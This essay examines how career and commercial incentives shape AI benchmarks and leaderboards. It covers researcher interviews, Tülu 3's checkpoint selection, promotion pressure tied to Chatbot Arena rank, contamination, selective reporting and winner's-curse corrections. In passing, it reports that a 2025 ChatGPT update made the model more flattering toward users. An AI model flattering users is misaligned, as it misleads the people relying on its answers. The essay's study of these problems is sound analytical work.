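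### Eight researchers and their leaderboards

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, asked eight computer scientists how they use leaderboards in their work. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in an interdisciplinary area left unnamed to protect that person's anonymity. Each filled in a questionnaire and then had a 30- to 45-minute interview, with questions on topics such as the last time they had chosen a model for a project. Sadeghi, then a master's student in language processing, did all the interviews and sorted the transcripts into themes.

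Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues in the same laboratory, experts they trusted or people they followed on social media. One language researcher put the influence of such advice at 90 per cent. They trusted their peers more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies selling the models. Several waited to see whether others took up a new model before trying it themselves.

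All three language researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art, but the researchers in the other areas felt no such pressure. Papers on human–computer interaction can use last year's model without objection, and reviewers judge privacy researchers on their proofs. One participant complained that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, which the university couldn't afford to run. Another looked for subjects that the leaderboards cover poorly, believing that new research comes from there.

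Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough way to shorten the list of candidate models. Their own tally gives this weaker support, recording the attitude in six people and the use of leaderboards as a filter in only three. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the interviewer showed everyone examples, so some of the distrust may have formed during the interview. The more specific complaints are easier to believe. Seven people knew that companies can train a model to do well on a fixed test, and seven wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs. All eight preferred rankings based on people's votes to rankings based on fixed tests, although five also mentioned that votes can be manipulated.

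A sample of eight people is too small to show how common any of this is. Sadeghi recruited them through one Canadian university and through acquaintances, already knew some of them, and relied on what they said about themselves. The contrast between language processing and everything else is based on three people in one group and five in the other, but it is consistent with the complaints about reviewing, which also come largely from language processing.

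The study is also about picking a tool, not deciding whom to admire or hire. The people who built a model presumably benefit when a whole laboratory recommends it, but nobody in the study described hiring someone for that reason. A reviewer who expects a comparison with the best model doesn't necessarily expect the author to beat that model.

### Being seen

Researchers show their colleagues how good they are through visible marks such as papers, scores and public praise. This peer signalling matters more in a crowded field, because fewer people have time to read the work. In *The Great AI Weirding*, the blogger deliprao quotes Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, as saying that typical applicants for faculty jobs there now have about 50 papers at leading conferences. When Recht graduated, one good paper was enough.

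According to deliprao, many industry laboratories reject applicants whose h-index is too low. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. He says that a high place on a leaderboard can also decide whether a hiring manager sees an application, and that a quick way to get one is to train an existing model briefly on an existing dataset with an existing script and upload the result. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, also ranked contestants by their combined results from separate contests.

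This is the most direct testimony that scores lead to jobs, but it comes from only two people's experience. Recht's figure describes the applicants, so it doesn't show how much the hiring committee cared about the fiftieth paper. Still, anyone who believes they need 50 papers will look for projects they can finish quickly. A popular benchmark helps because the data, the code and the methods to beat already exist. Church and Kordoni think many students choose their projects this way, by looking on Papers With Code for something likely to succeed at the next conference. Senior researchers used to have more say over what the field worked on, but the agenda now depends more on clicks and downloads, and students far outnumber professors.

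Attention from outside the field can bring researchers money. Lipton, who has worked with investors, found that they are sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research has been in the news. He and Steinhardt suspect that this encourages authors to describe their programs in human terms, such as a "simulated brain", because journalists like such descriptions. For a professor with a start-up, the commercial reward is hard to separate from the academic one.

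The interviews suggest that a popular social media post can get a model used, but its effect on a researcher's citations is harder to determine. Good papers attract both posts and citations, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that posts increase citations. A fair test would be to promote some papers at random and compare their citations with those of similar papers that weren't promoted.

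### What an unknown researcher gains

In December 2006 Simon Funk, a contestant in the Netflix Prize, explained his method on his personal website. It was a simple form of matrix factorisation that ignored missing ratings, and it worked so well that many other teams adopted it. They didn't need to know who Funk was or where he had studied, because they could run the method and check its error.

This is the best argument for giving credit to scores. Where people judge work by reputation, the famous get more than their share, as Merton observed. A shared test gives a newcomer a way to win against them that they can't easily dismiss. It also makes false claims easier to catch, and it saves small groups the cost of collecting their own data. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, who are critical of much else in the field, count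 the level playing field among its good habits. Even Rendle and colleagues, having shown that five years of progress on a benchmark were largely an illusion, recommend more standard benchmarks. They think that isolated experiments, with the author's own choice of data and rivals, are worse. (Whether a score keeps its meaning when thousands of people compete for it is a separate question.)

The argument was stronger in 2006 than it is now. Funk could work at home, but the participant whose reviewers wanted a larger model couldn't compete on those terms, however good the idea. Even the Netflix Prize went to a team led by researchers from a large company. A method also has to be ready before it can do well on a test. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of machine translation with neural networks, which researchers had tried by 1997. The older statistical systems had been tuned for years and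 kept winning until faster chips and more data became available. In those years, a newcomer with a better idea probably couldn't have beaten the establishment without also having a better score.

### Giving credit for other things

Psychologists changed some of the rewards in their field after discovering in the early 2010s that many of their findings did not hold up. One journal began to print a badge on papers whose authors had made their data public. The share of its papers with public data rose from 3 to 39 per cent, according to a study by Kidwell and colleagues that Bell and Kampman cite. The increase suggests that researchers will change what they do for quite modest recognition.

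A badge for open data would do less for machine learning, where sharing data and code is already common. It would not have helped with MovieLens, where the data were public and anyone could have rerun the old methods but had no reason to. A badge for properly tuning the rival methods would address the problem more directly, but checking the tuning might take a reviewer weeks, whereas checking whether data are online takes a minute.

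Another approach is to publish results that don't improve on existing methods. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Position*, and admit that conferences have rejected some of their own papers for lack of competitive results. They point out that when such results go unpublished, other people waste time and computing power on ideas that have already failed. Some outlets exist, including a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. But an online journal for negative results had published little in recent years, and a special issue on unexpected results had no successor.

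An obvious objection to publishing failures is that a method may fail because of a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that a method may also succeed because of lucky settings or a convenient choice of data. That is true but incomplete, because there are endless ways to make a method fail, and an author who could publish failures as easily as successes would have less reason to look for the mistake. As a safeguard, Karl and colleagues want authors to publish clear, usable code so that others can check whether a surprising failure comes from a poor implementation. They also see little point in publishing a failure that anyone could have predicted, and they want authors to try to explain why the method failed so that other researchers can learn from it.

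Finding a weakness in somebody else's successful method already brings credit. In 2014 researchers reported that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and an area of research grew out of that finding. But researchers whose own ideas don't work get no credit. Karl and colleagues also cite an economic model of competing researchers, in which publishing failures benefits both the researchers and society, provided that the winner doesn't get all the rewards. If that is right, the reform will be hardest to introduce where researchers compete most intensely for record scores.

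Karl and colleagues also suggest that reviewers first judge a paper's idea and planned experiments without seeing the results. Psychology has a stricter version, the registered report, in which a journal decides whether to accept a study before the experiment takes place and then publishes it whatever the results. Their proposal would still let reviewers see the results before the final decision, so a disappointing score could get a paper rejected. But a conference that tried it would learn how often reviewers who liked a plan changed their minds after seeing the score, which is close to the measurement missing from the complaints about reviewing.

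Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, wants reviewers to judge a paper's idea, by which he means a claim about how a system works that is specific enough to yield a prediction researchers could check in a real model. His invented example is that a language model sticks more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. A researcher could test this with prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a few older, freely available models, and include a different kind of network that shouldn't show the effect. If the similarity between prompt and answer didn't rise with prompt length, the idea would be wrong. Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers not to reject such a paper for failing to set a record, and not to demand bigger models unless the claim is about them.

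Diaz-Rodriguez expects this to help researchers with little money, and for experiments like this one it should. But the Netflix Prize helped outsiders because they could win without anyone liking their ideas. Reviewers who must judge whether an idea is deep will probably favour one from a famous laboratory, particularly if they can guess who wrote the paper. Diaz-Rodriguez also discusses the worry that researchers will design small experiments to confirm what they already believe. He proposes that they state in advance what they expect to see and where they expect not to see it. This makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, though they still choose the test.

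A conference can reward both novelty and results. Lotfi and colleagues propose that it rank the same papers in several ways and accept the best from each list. Suppose three papers compete for two places. The first gets 9 for novelty and 3 for results, the second gets 6 and 7, and the third gets 4 and 9. If the conference averages the marks, the second and third get in with 6.5 each, and the first, the most original, misses out with 6. If it gives one place for novelty and one for results, the first and third get in. The second paper, which was fairly good on both, loses its place, and its author might reasonably think this unfair. Authors would also learn to aim for one list or the other, but some would then have a career reason to try something that doesn't yet raise a score.

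## Careers inside AI companies and what goes into the final model

Changing what conferences reward would have only a limited effect on ChatGPT or Claude, because the people who build them can have successful careers without publishing. Career incentives could affect these models only by influencing which work a company puts into them and whom it promotes for that work.

### A thousand versions of Tülu 3

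Companies say little about how they make these decisions. Lambert helped build Tülu 3 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. He describes the project in some detail in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in his newsletter, Interconnects. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and had more than 20 authors. The team looked for the post-training that would give Meta's three Llama 3.1 base models the best results on about ten target tests. Roughly 80 per cent of the experiments used the smallest model, because a training run on it took less than a day.

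The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, and hundreds came from separate experiments. In one of these experiments, someone might add more algebra problems to the training data, retrain the model, run the tests and keep the change if the scores go up. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The team trained many models in the last few weeks.

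The target tests Lambert names in his lecture cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. None of them measures flattery, so picking the checkpoint with the highest scores selects neither for nor against it, unless the changes that raise the scores also affect flattery.

Luck also affects which checkpoint a team chooses. While working on a later model, Ai2 researchers ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 points. If a team had 100 equally good checkpoints and that much noise, the highest-scoring one would score about 2.2 points above its true level. Averaging ten tests with similar, independent noise would cut the error to about 0.7 points. So a researcher whose change gained a point on one test may get credit for an improvement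 that isn't real, much like the lucky laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

According to Lambert, the big companies work the same way but with more tests, and evaluations there are "more of a training target than a monitoring lens". He puts the number of evaluations in the hundreds in his newsletter and at about 50 in his lecture, perhaps because the lecture covers only the priorities. He saw the work on Tülu 3 firsthand, but he knows about the companies from their published reports and from conversations with people who work there.

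### How IFBench reached OpenAI

The third premise is that the scores that bring researchers credit also guide training. IFBench, a public test that Ai2 released in 2025, provides some support for this. Like IFEval, it measures how well a model follows instructions, but it has more kinds of constraint and takes its prompts from a different source. A constraint might be to answer in under 50 words and mention Paris twice.

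In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, Lambert says he told colleagues that they should aim to get at least two leading laboratories to adopt IFBench. He then messaged various people, and someone at OpenAI replied that the company had added it to its internal evaluations the week before.

This is a first-hand account of a private message, and it leaves open what OpenAI did with the scores. OpenAI may have used them to choose between checkpoints, or ignored them. Still, the account shows that a company can add an outside test to its evaluations within weeks.

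Ross Taylor, a co-founder of Papers With Code who later worked on language models at Meta, thinks this gives the people who make tests unusual power. Researchers used to avoid making tests because they preferred to train models. Now, he said, a small university group can set a goal that the whole field pursues. If he is right, an ambitious researcher could advance their career and improve models by measuring something that companies neglect, such as how candidly a model responds to a bad business plan.

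### Getting one's work into the model

A company may train hundreds of experimental models but release only a few, so its employees have reason to compete over what goes into the released ones. In his newsletter, Lambert advises managers not to force each colleague's contribution into the final model or let in teams that are defending their territory. He expects the whole process to break down if senior directors insist on results from their own departments before allowing a release. He also observes that a lot of the glamorous work isn't very helpful and that much of the useful work, especially on data, has little prestige.

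These are his opinions, formed at Ai2 and in off-the-record talks with leaders of the big laboratories, and he names no company. His warnings suggest that what he describes does happen, but we can't tell from them how often.

Lambert came closer to naming a case when he and Taylor discussed Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the industry, had reported rumours that Meta changed the mix of pretraining data halfway through training. Lambert suggested that middle managers may have wanted their data in the model to get promoted. This is a guess about motive, based on a rumour. He added that he didn't think most laboratories did this with their leading models, or that Meta normally did, and he put it down to unusual pressure. Taylor replied that all the laboratories are chaotic, but he neither confirmed nor denied the part about promotions.

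If Lambert guessed correctly, the managers had a different incentive from chasing benchmarks. A manager who gets promoted because the model contains her data gains even if the data lower its scores. The company gains nothing, so this behaviour would be hard to explain commercially.

Taylor argues more broadly that politics limits most large language-model projects more than a shortage of talent does. In his view, machine learning depends mostly on running many experiments, which takes hard work, good infrastructure and computing power. He thinks the laboratories all have clever people and differ little in talent, so when one produces a poor model, the likely reason is that it failed to get resources to the people who could use them. Taylor says this view comes from his own "n=1 experience". His opinion is informed, but a project can also fail because its managers made an honest technical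 mistake, which might look like politics from outside. He also expects organisational chaos to matter little in the long run compared with growth in computing power, although a lost year or two can matter a lot to somebody's career.

A model can also get worse when every contribution has passed its test. OpenAI says it usually tests many small adjustments to ChatGPT separately and then combines them. Each change in the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering had looked beneficial on its own, so anyone who had worked on one could have honestly reported a success. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone received credit for one of these changes, so the link to careers is only a possibility.

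Some laboratories now give each team its own part of the work by training specialist models and then merging them. Lambert and Timbers, a colleague from Ai2, discuss this practice in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Xiaomi used about six specialists for its MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026, and DeepSeek used more than ten for V4 in April. Laboratories do this partly because training a single model on mathematics, programming and agent tasks together eventually improves one at the expense of another, and partly because separate groups can work at the same time. Lambert thinks Tülu 3's method was simple largely because Ai2 couldn't expand its organisation as Meta could.

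When each team trains its own specialist model, it can show what it has achieved without fighting over a shared training run. But a team that owns the mathematics model will probably care most about the mathematics score. Honesty about a weak business plan isn't part of mathematics or programming, so unless a company makes it somebody's job, there may be no team to defend it when the specialist models are merged.

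### Promotion for a higher rank

The most direct testimony about promotion comes from Edwin Chen, head of Surge AI, which sells AI labs data for training and testing models. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), he discussed Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena on which users vote for one of two anonymous answers. He said researchers tell Surge that climbing it is "the only way I'm going to get promoted" that year, even though they expect it to make their model less accurate.

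Chen was repeating what researchers had told him, and he didn't say how many there were or where they worked. Surge also sells careful ratings by experts, which he presents as a better guide than the votes of casual users, so he benefits if people distrust the leaderboard. But the laboratories he was criticising are his customers, which gives him some reason not to exaggerate. His remark concerns promotion, not salaries or bonuses. A company's promotion criteria and bonus terms would be much better evidence, especially alongside records of what happened to the people who raised a score.

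If the researchers are right about accuracy, their employers are rewarding one part of the job at the expense of another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of this problem in 1991. A simplified example shows how it works.

Suppose that a researcher has ten hours to improve a chatbot. She can work on its mathematics, which a benchmark measures, or on its honesty, which nobody measures. Each gets harder to improve as she goes on, so $m$ hours on mathematics bring a gain of $\sqrt{m}$ points and $h$ hours on honesty bring $\sqrt{h}$. She and the company both value a point of either equally. The company then offers her a reward for mathematics, worth $b$ to her per point. She now divides her time to maximise

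$$(1+b)\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{h}, \qquad \text{where } m + h = 10.$$

The best division for her is the one where $m/h = (1+b)^2$.

| Reward per point of mathematics ($b$) | Hours on mathematics | Hours on honesty | Gain in mathematics | Gain in honesty | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With a reward of 1, the researcher moves three hours of work from honesty to mathematics. This makes the chatbot worse, though the benchmark gain rises by about a quarter and the company may think its money was well spent. She still cares about honesty as much as before. A promotion would have the same effect as a bonus if she wanted it as much.

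The reward could still be worthwhile if it made her work harder. If she would work only six hours without it, three on each task, the total gain would be 3.46. Working ten hours with the reward, eight on the rewarded task and two on honesty, would raise the total to 4.24, although the gain from honesty would fall from 1.73 to 1.41. Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes luck in the measurements and employees who dislike risk. They conclude that if an important task is impossible to measure, and people will do some work anyway, a fixed salary can be better than paying for results. Their best-known example is a school that pays teachers for test scores and gets less teaching of anything the tests leave out.

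The harm depends on the two goals competing, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument. Here they compete for the researcher's time. A company can reduce the harm by measuring the neglected task, as OpenAI did when it added sycophancy tests to its release process after the April update.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one employee and the rest to another. Lambert similarly suggests that large laboratories have one team work on post-training methods while others handle the model's character, though his aim is better coordination. But all the teams' work goes into the same chatbot, so somebody has to decide how much of the mathematics score to give up for more honest answers. If that person's promotion depends on the score, they have the same incentive to favour measurable work that dividing the tasks was meant to remove.

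### Orders from above

Chen himself gives a commercial reason for the pressure on researchers. He says corporate customers ask the sales staff why they should buy a model ranked only fifth on the leaderboard. The sales staff want a better rank, managers make it a goal, and the researchers who achieve it get promoted. On this account, the company's need for revenue explains the behaviour, and career incentives are only how managers get employees to meet that need.

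There is good evidence that executives give such orders. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff that "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena" and called for better use of signals from users, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tangermann describes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, writes that OpenAI executives had set a goal that October of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Meta also wanted a high ranking, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that it tested numerous private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

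For flattery, commercial pressure is a better-supported explanation than the pursuit of benchmark scores. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers, a comparison ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, so a researcher whose promotion depended on those tests would have had little reason to continue. But GPT-4o was popular with users, and engineers therefore kept relying on users' preferences in later updates, even though some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

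Several senior researchers have left OpenAI after their priorities diverged from the company's. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on its first reasoning models, said on a podcast that he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he said was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first, The Decoder reports. That may not have been his only reason for leaving. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), by Financial Times journalists in The Irish Times, cites people familiar with the dispute who said that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach. Vallone, who led research on model policy, joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Two people familiar with her exit told the same journalists that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to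 ChatGPT.

In these cases the researchers' own aims did not prevail, as the commercial explanation predicts. The departures may also have a lasting effect on who works at a company. If people who object to the company's metrics leave and people who are comfortable with them stay, the remaining staff will raise those metrics willingly, and the company won't need to use promotions to push them.

### Separating careers from commerce

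A company that wants a higher leaderboard rank will naturally promote researchers who deliver it, but this may also discourage them from reporting the drawbacks. Customers ask about rank because they have no easy way to judge accuracy. A researcher who knows that climbing the leaderboard will make the model less accurate might say so if he had nothing to lose. When his promotion depends on the rank, he has a reason to keep quiet, and the executives may never learn that customers are getting a worse product.

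Tülu 3 shows that people seek high scores even when they have no product to sell. Lambert says in the Interconnects discussion with Timbers that much of the work was an attempt to beat Llama 3's post-training results. But this is weak evidence for a career motive, because a laboratory that publishes its methods needs some comparison to show that they work, and a non-profit also has funders to impress. The team's later behaviour is better evidence of individual interests. Lambert writes in his Interconnects post that the team didn't go straight on to Tülu 4 because people wanted to do other things. He notes that companies whose income depends directly on training don't have to allow for this.

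A company could test whether promotion incentives have an effect of their own by changing its promotion rules in some teams while keeping its products, customers and sales targets the same. Suppose half the post-training teams stopped counting leaderboard rank in their yearly reviews. If those teams then pursued rank less, even though executives still asked for it, that would be evidence that promotion incentives do more than pass on what executives want. Another test would compare researchers who are about to look for a job with colleagues who plan to stay. Those about to look should care more about public scores, because rival companies can see those but not private ones.

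Timing could also make careers favour headline scores more strongly than sales do. In his conversation with Lambert, Taylor described three stages of reaction to a new model. On the first day, people see the headline benchmark numbers, which he considers mostly worthless. On the second, they post the results of their own odd tests. After a week or two, they have used the model enough to know whether it is good. A company that depends on subscriptions has to satisfy people at the last stage, whereas an employee can put the first day's numbers in her performance review whatever happens later. However, investors may also react to the first day's numbers, so a company raising money may have its own reason to favour them.

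Lambert's favourite counter-example is Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. He told Taylor that he thinks of it as "the release that ended eval chasing". In his view, its published scores were unimpressive, but people who used the model were very satisfied. He considered this bold for a company that was constantly raising money, since a single worried investor could mean a lot of calls for the chief executive. Chen also praises Anthropic for being principled about what it optimises, but Anthropic is probably a customer of his company, Surge, which his host introduced as a supplier to every leading laboratory.

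Lambert's phrase is too strong for the industry as a whole. In the same conversation he said that Chinese developers were still optimising for benchmarks more than OpenAI and Google were, and a year later he still described evaluations as training targets. Anthropic may also have been optimising for private tests that matched what its customers wanted. But if Lambert is right about Claude 4, commercial pressure doesn't always lead companies to chase benchmark scores, and a company can do well by accepting unimpressive scores at launch. It would be useful to know how Anthropic judged the work of the people who built that model, and whether any of them had to explain the scores in a performance review.

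## Benchmark-chasing and when it misleads

Benchmark-chasing is work aimed at raising a score rather than improving the ability the score is meant to measure. People use the term for at least five practices, which range from cheating to the everyday work of competent developers. These practices distort scores by very different amounts.

### Five ways to raise a score

The crudest way to inflate a benchmark score is to train a model on the test's own questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a web page reproduces mathematics problems from a benchmark, along with the solutions. If a developer includes that page in the training data, the model may give the right answers without being able to solve similar problems. A developer who does this on purpose and presents the score as evidence of ability is being dishonest. Contamination also happens by accident, because nobody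 can read all the web pages in a large model's training data.

Developers can at least check whether test items have accidentally leaked into training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that paraphrased questions can get past a search for matching text alone. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) takes the strictest view and recommends treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model, a standard by which most well-known benchmarks have leaked.

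*Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of French and English language models, treats deliberate contamination as a game between developers. Each picks a level of contamination $c_i$ between 0 and 1. A developer who contaminates at all gets roughly

$$m(c_i - \bar{c}) - (\gamma + \alpha c_i) - \beta\,p(c_i)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the other developers' average level and $m$ is how strongly contamination raises scores. The middle term covers the direct costs, including some loss of general ability, and the last is the chance of getting caught times the penalty. The other developers' choices add or subtract a fixed amount, so they don't affect which level is best for anyone. If contamination pays for one developer, it pays for every developer with the same costs. All of them then contaminate equally, the first term falls to zero, and they bear the costs without anyone having moved up the ranking.

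A developer can also train a model on the type of task a test contains without using the test's own questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this openly. It ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, teaches a simple program to recognise the top tenth, and trains the language model on what the program selects. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practices "training on the test task" and stress that they are not malpractice. A company that wants its chatbot to be good at mathematics has to train it on mathematics, but researchers dispute whether one can fairly compare the resulting score with that of a model without such preparation.

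Tuning repeatedly against the same test is harder to notice. A researcher tries a setting, looks at the test score, changes the setting and tries again. No test question enters the training data, but the researcher's choices gradually come to depend on the test. In principle, this can raise the score a lot without any improvement in ability. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They keep the sets that score above 50 per cent, reverse every answer in those that score below it, and then take the majority answer to each question. The combined answers will be about 60 per cent correct.

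Tuning is ordinary development as long as the final score comes from fresh data. If that score comes from the test used for tuning, readers should at least know. As a safeguard, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes that researchers consult the test data only through an algorithm whose output barely depends on any single item.

Reporting the best of several attempts is also partly legitimate. A team that trains ten versions of a model should release the best one. But the team misleads people if it publishes the best score without mentioning the other nine versions, as when a company tests many private versions on a public leaderboard and publishes only the top result. Many researchers probably do this without meaning to deceive, because they don't realise how much of the best score is due to luck.

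Finally, researchers can choose tests that favour their model. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks, six different models came first. A researcher who runs all eight and reports only the four on which her model won is being dishonest. But someone has to choose the tests, and it is often debatable which ones are relevant. In *On Benchmarks*, Vivalt expects that researchers in the social sciences will define their task narrowly enough to avoid an inconvenient test and then draw broad conclusions anyway. She wants them to list the benchmarks they considered and explain why they left some out.

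Companies also have a commercial incentive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that put effort into influencing benchmark design. In the model, they gain more from this as scores matter more for market access, regulation or reputation.

### How lucky the winner is

Suppose ten models would each solve 80 per cent of all programming tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 500 of those tasks. A model will do a bit better or worse than 80 per cent depending on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The standard deviation of its score is

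$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. If the ten scores are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the highest will exceed the true level by about $1.54s$ on average, which is 2.8 points. A team with these ten models will therefore report about 82.8 per cent. About four times in five, it will beat a rival whose only model can really solve 81 per cent.

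The expected excess grows with the number of models, but more and more slowly. It is $0.56s$ for two models, $1.54s$ for ten and $2.51s$ for a hundred. Using four times as many test tasks would halve $s$, and therefore halve the expected excess.

Real models' scores are correlated, because the models are tested on the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones. If a benchmark happens to contain a lot of easy tasks, every score goes up and no model gains on the others. When each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the excess for ten models falls to $1.54s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would reduce the excess from 2.8 points to 1.4.

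Statisticians call this excess the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate it for real leaderboards and subtract it. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 tasks from real software projects, for which they had results from 173 models. The calculation has five steps.

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models by their scores on that draw.
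3. Take the model in first place and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or about 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

Each draw of tasks serves as the benchmark, and scores on the full set are treated as the true scores. The draws have fewer than 500 tasks because many models score almost the same. With a full-sized draw, the small gaps between them would count as real differences, even though those gaps may be due to luck.

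On SWE-bench Verified the excess was 0.9 points, and removing it lowers the two models tied for first place from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. A separate check of different ways of drawing the tasks gave estimates between 1.1 and 1.2 points, so the exact figure is a little uncertain. Xu and colleagues also group models whose plausible positions overlap.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the top group |
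|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

The correction for LiveBench was 3.86 points, the largest among 14 benchmarks. To test the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

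New records often beat the old ones by less than about a point. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. If people got credit for all 13, some of them were probably credited for luck.

The correction uses only the models on the leaderboard. If a company submits the best of ten private attempts, the correction can't account for the other nine. It also doesn't remove the effects of contamination or repeated tuning.

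### A contest between two kinds of work

A researcher who wants a high score also has to decide how to spend her time. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model this as a contest in which each person's expected performance is

$$\mu = \nu(a, \theta) + \xi(b).$$

Here $a$ is creative effort, such as devising a new method, which achieves more for people with greater ability $\theta$. Mechanistic effort, $b$, is routine work, such as trying thousands of settings, which helps everyone equally. The organiser wants creative work but sees only the total. Contestants gain from their performance, for instance through reputation, and from prizes for their rank, such as money, a grant or a promotion. Each additional unit of effort is harder for them than the last.

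An example with invented formulas shows the main result. Suppose $b$ hours of tuning add $10\ln(1+b)$ points for anybody, while $a$ hours of original work add $5\ln(1+a)$ points for an expert and only $\ln(1+a)$ for a novice. For simplicity, both work the same total number of hours, which they divide to get the most points.

| | Novice: original work | Novice: tuning | Expert: original work | Expert: tuning |
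|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize, 4 hours | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Modest prize, 7 hours | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Large prize, 20 hours | 1 | 19 | 6.3 | 13.7 |

With a modest prize, the novice works harder but spends all the extra time on tuning. Qiu and colleagues call it performance manipulation when competition makes someone do more mechanistic work but no more creative work. In their model, only people of low ability do this. By this definition, the expert isn't manipulating performance, even though two of her three extra hours also go into tuning.

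When the prize is large, contestants spend so many hours tuning that another hour adds little, and even the novice does better by trying something original. Qiu and colleagues conclude that organisers should make prizes steeper. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, by contrast, intense competition drove out careful work. The results differ because creative work in the contest always raises a person's expected score, whereas a careful laboratory in the simulation publishes less than a careless one. Steeper rewards therefore make sense only where better work also scores better.

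Qiu and colleagues used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 programs that contestants had shared publicly after 28 Kaggle prediction contests between 2010 and 2021. Contestants whom Kaggle classed as experts used about 50 per cent more creative techniques than the others and about the same number of mechanistic ones. This fits the theoretical model's assumption about ability, but it doesn't test the claim that competition causes manipulation, which would require observing similar people working without a contest. The sample is also unusual, because only about 3 per cent of entries came with shared code, and Kaggle awards expert status based on the popularity of that code.

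The division between routine work and new ideas is also questionable. When Rendle and colleagues reran old film recommendation methods, careful tuning produced better predictions than five years of new ideas had. Routine work such as tuning misleads people only when it raises the score without making the model better on new data.

### How many tasks to train on

Many benchmarks combine the scores from dozens of tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of those tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. The paper treats the benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task's test data amounts to bribing that voter. It assumes that a model scores 100 per cent on any task it has trained on and that its scores on all the others stay the same.

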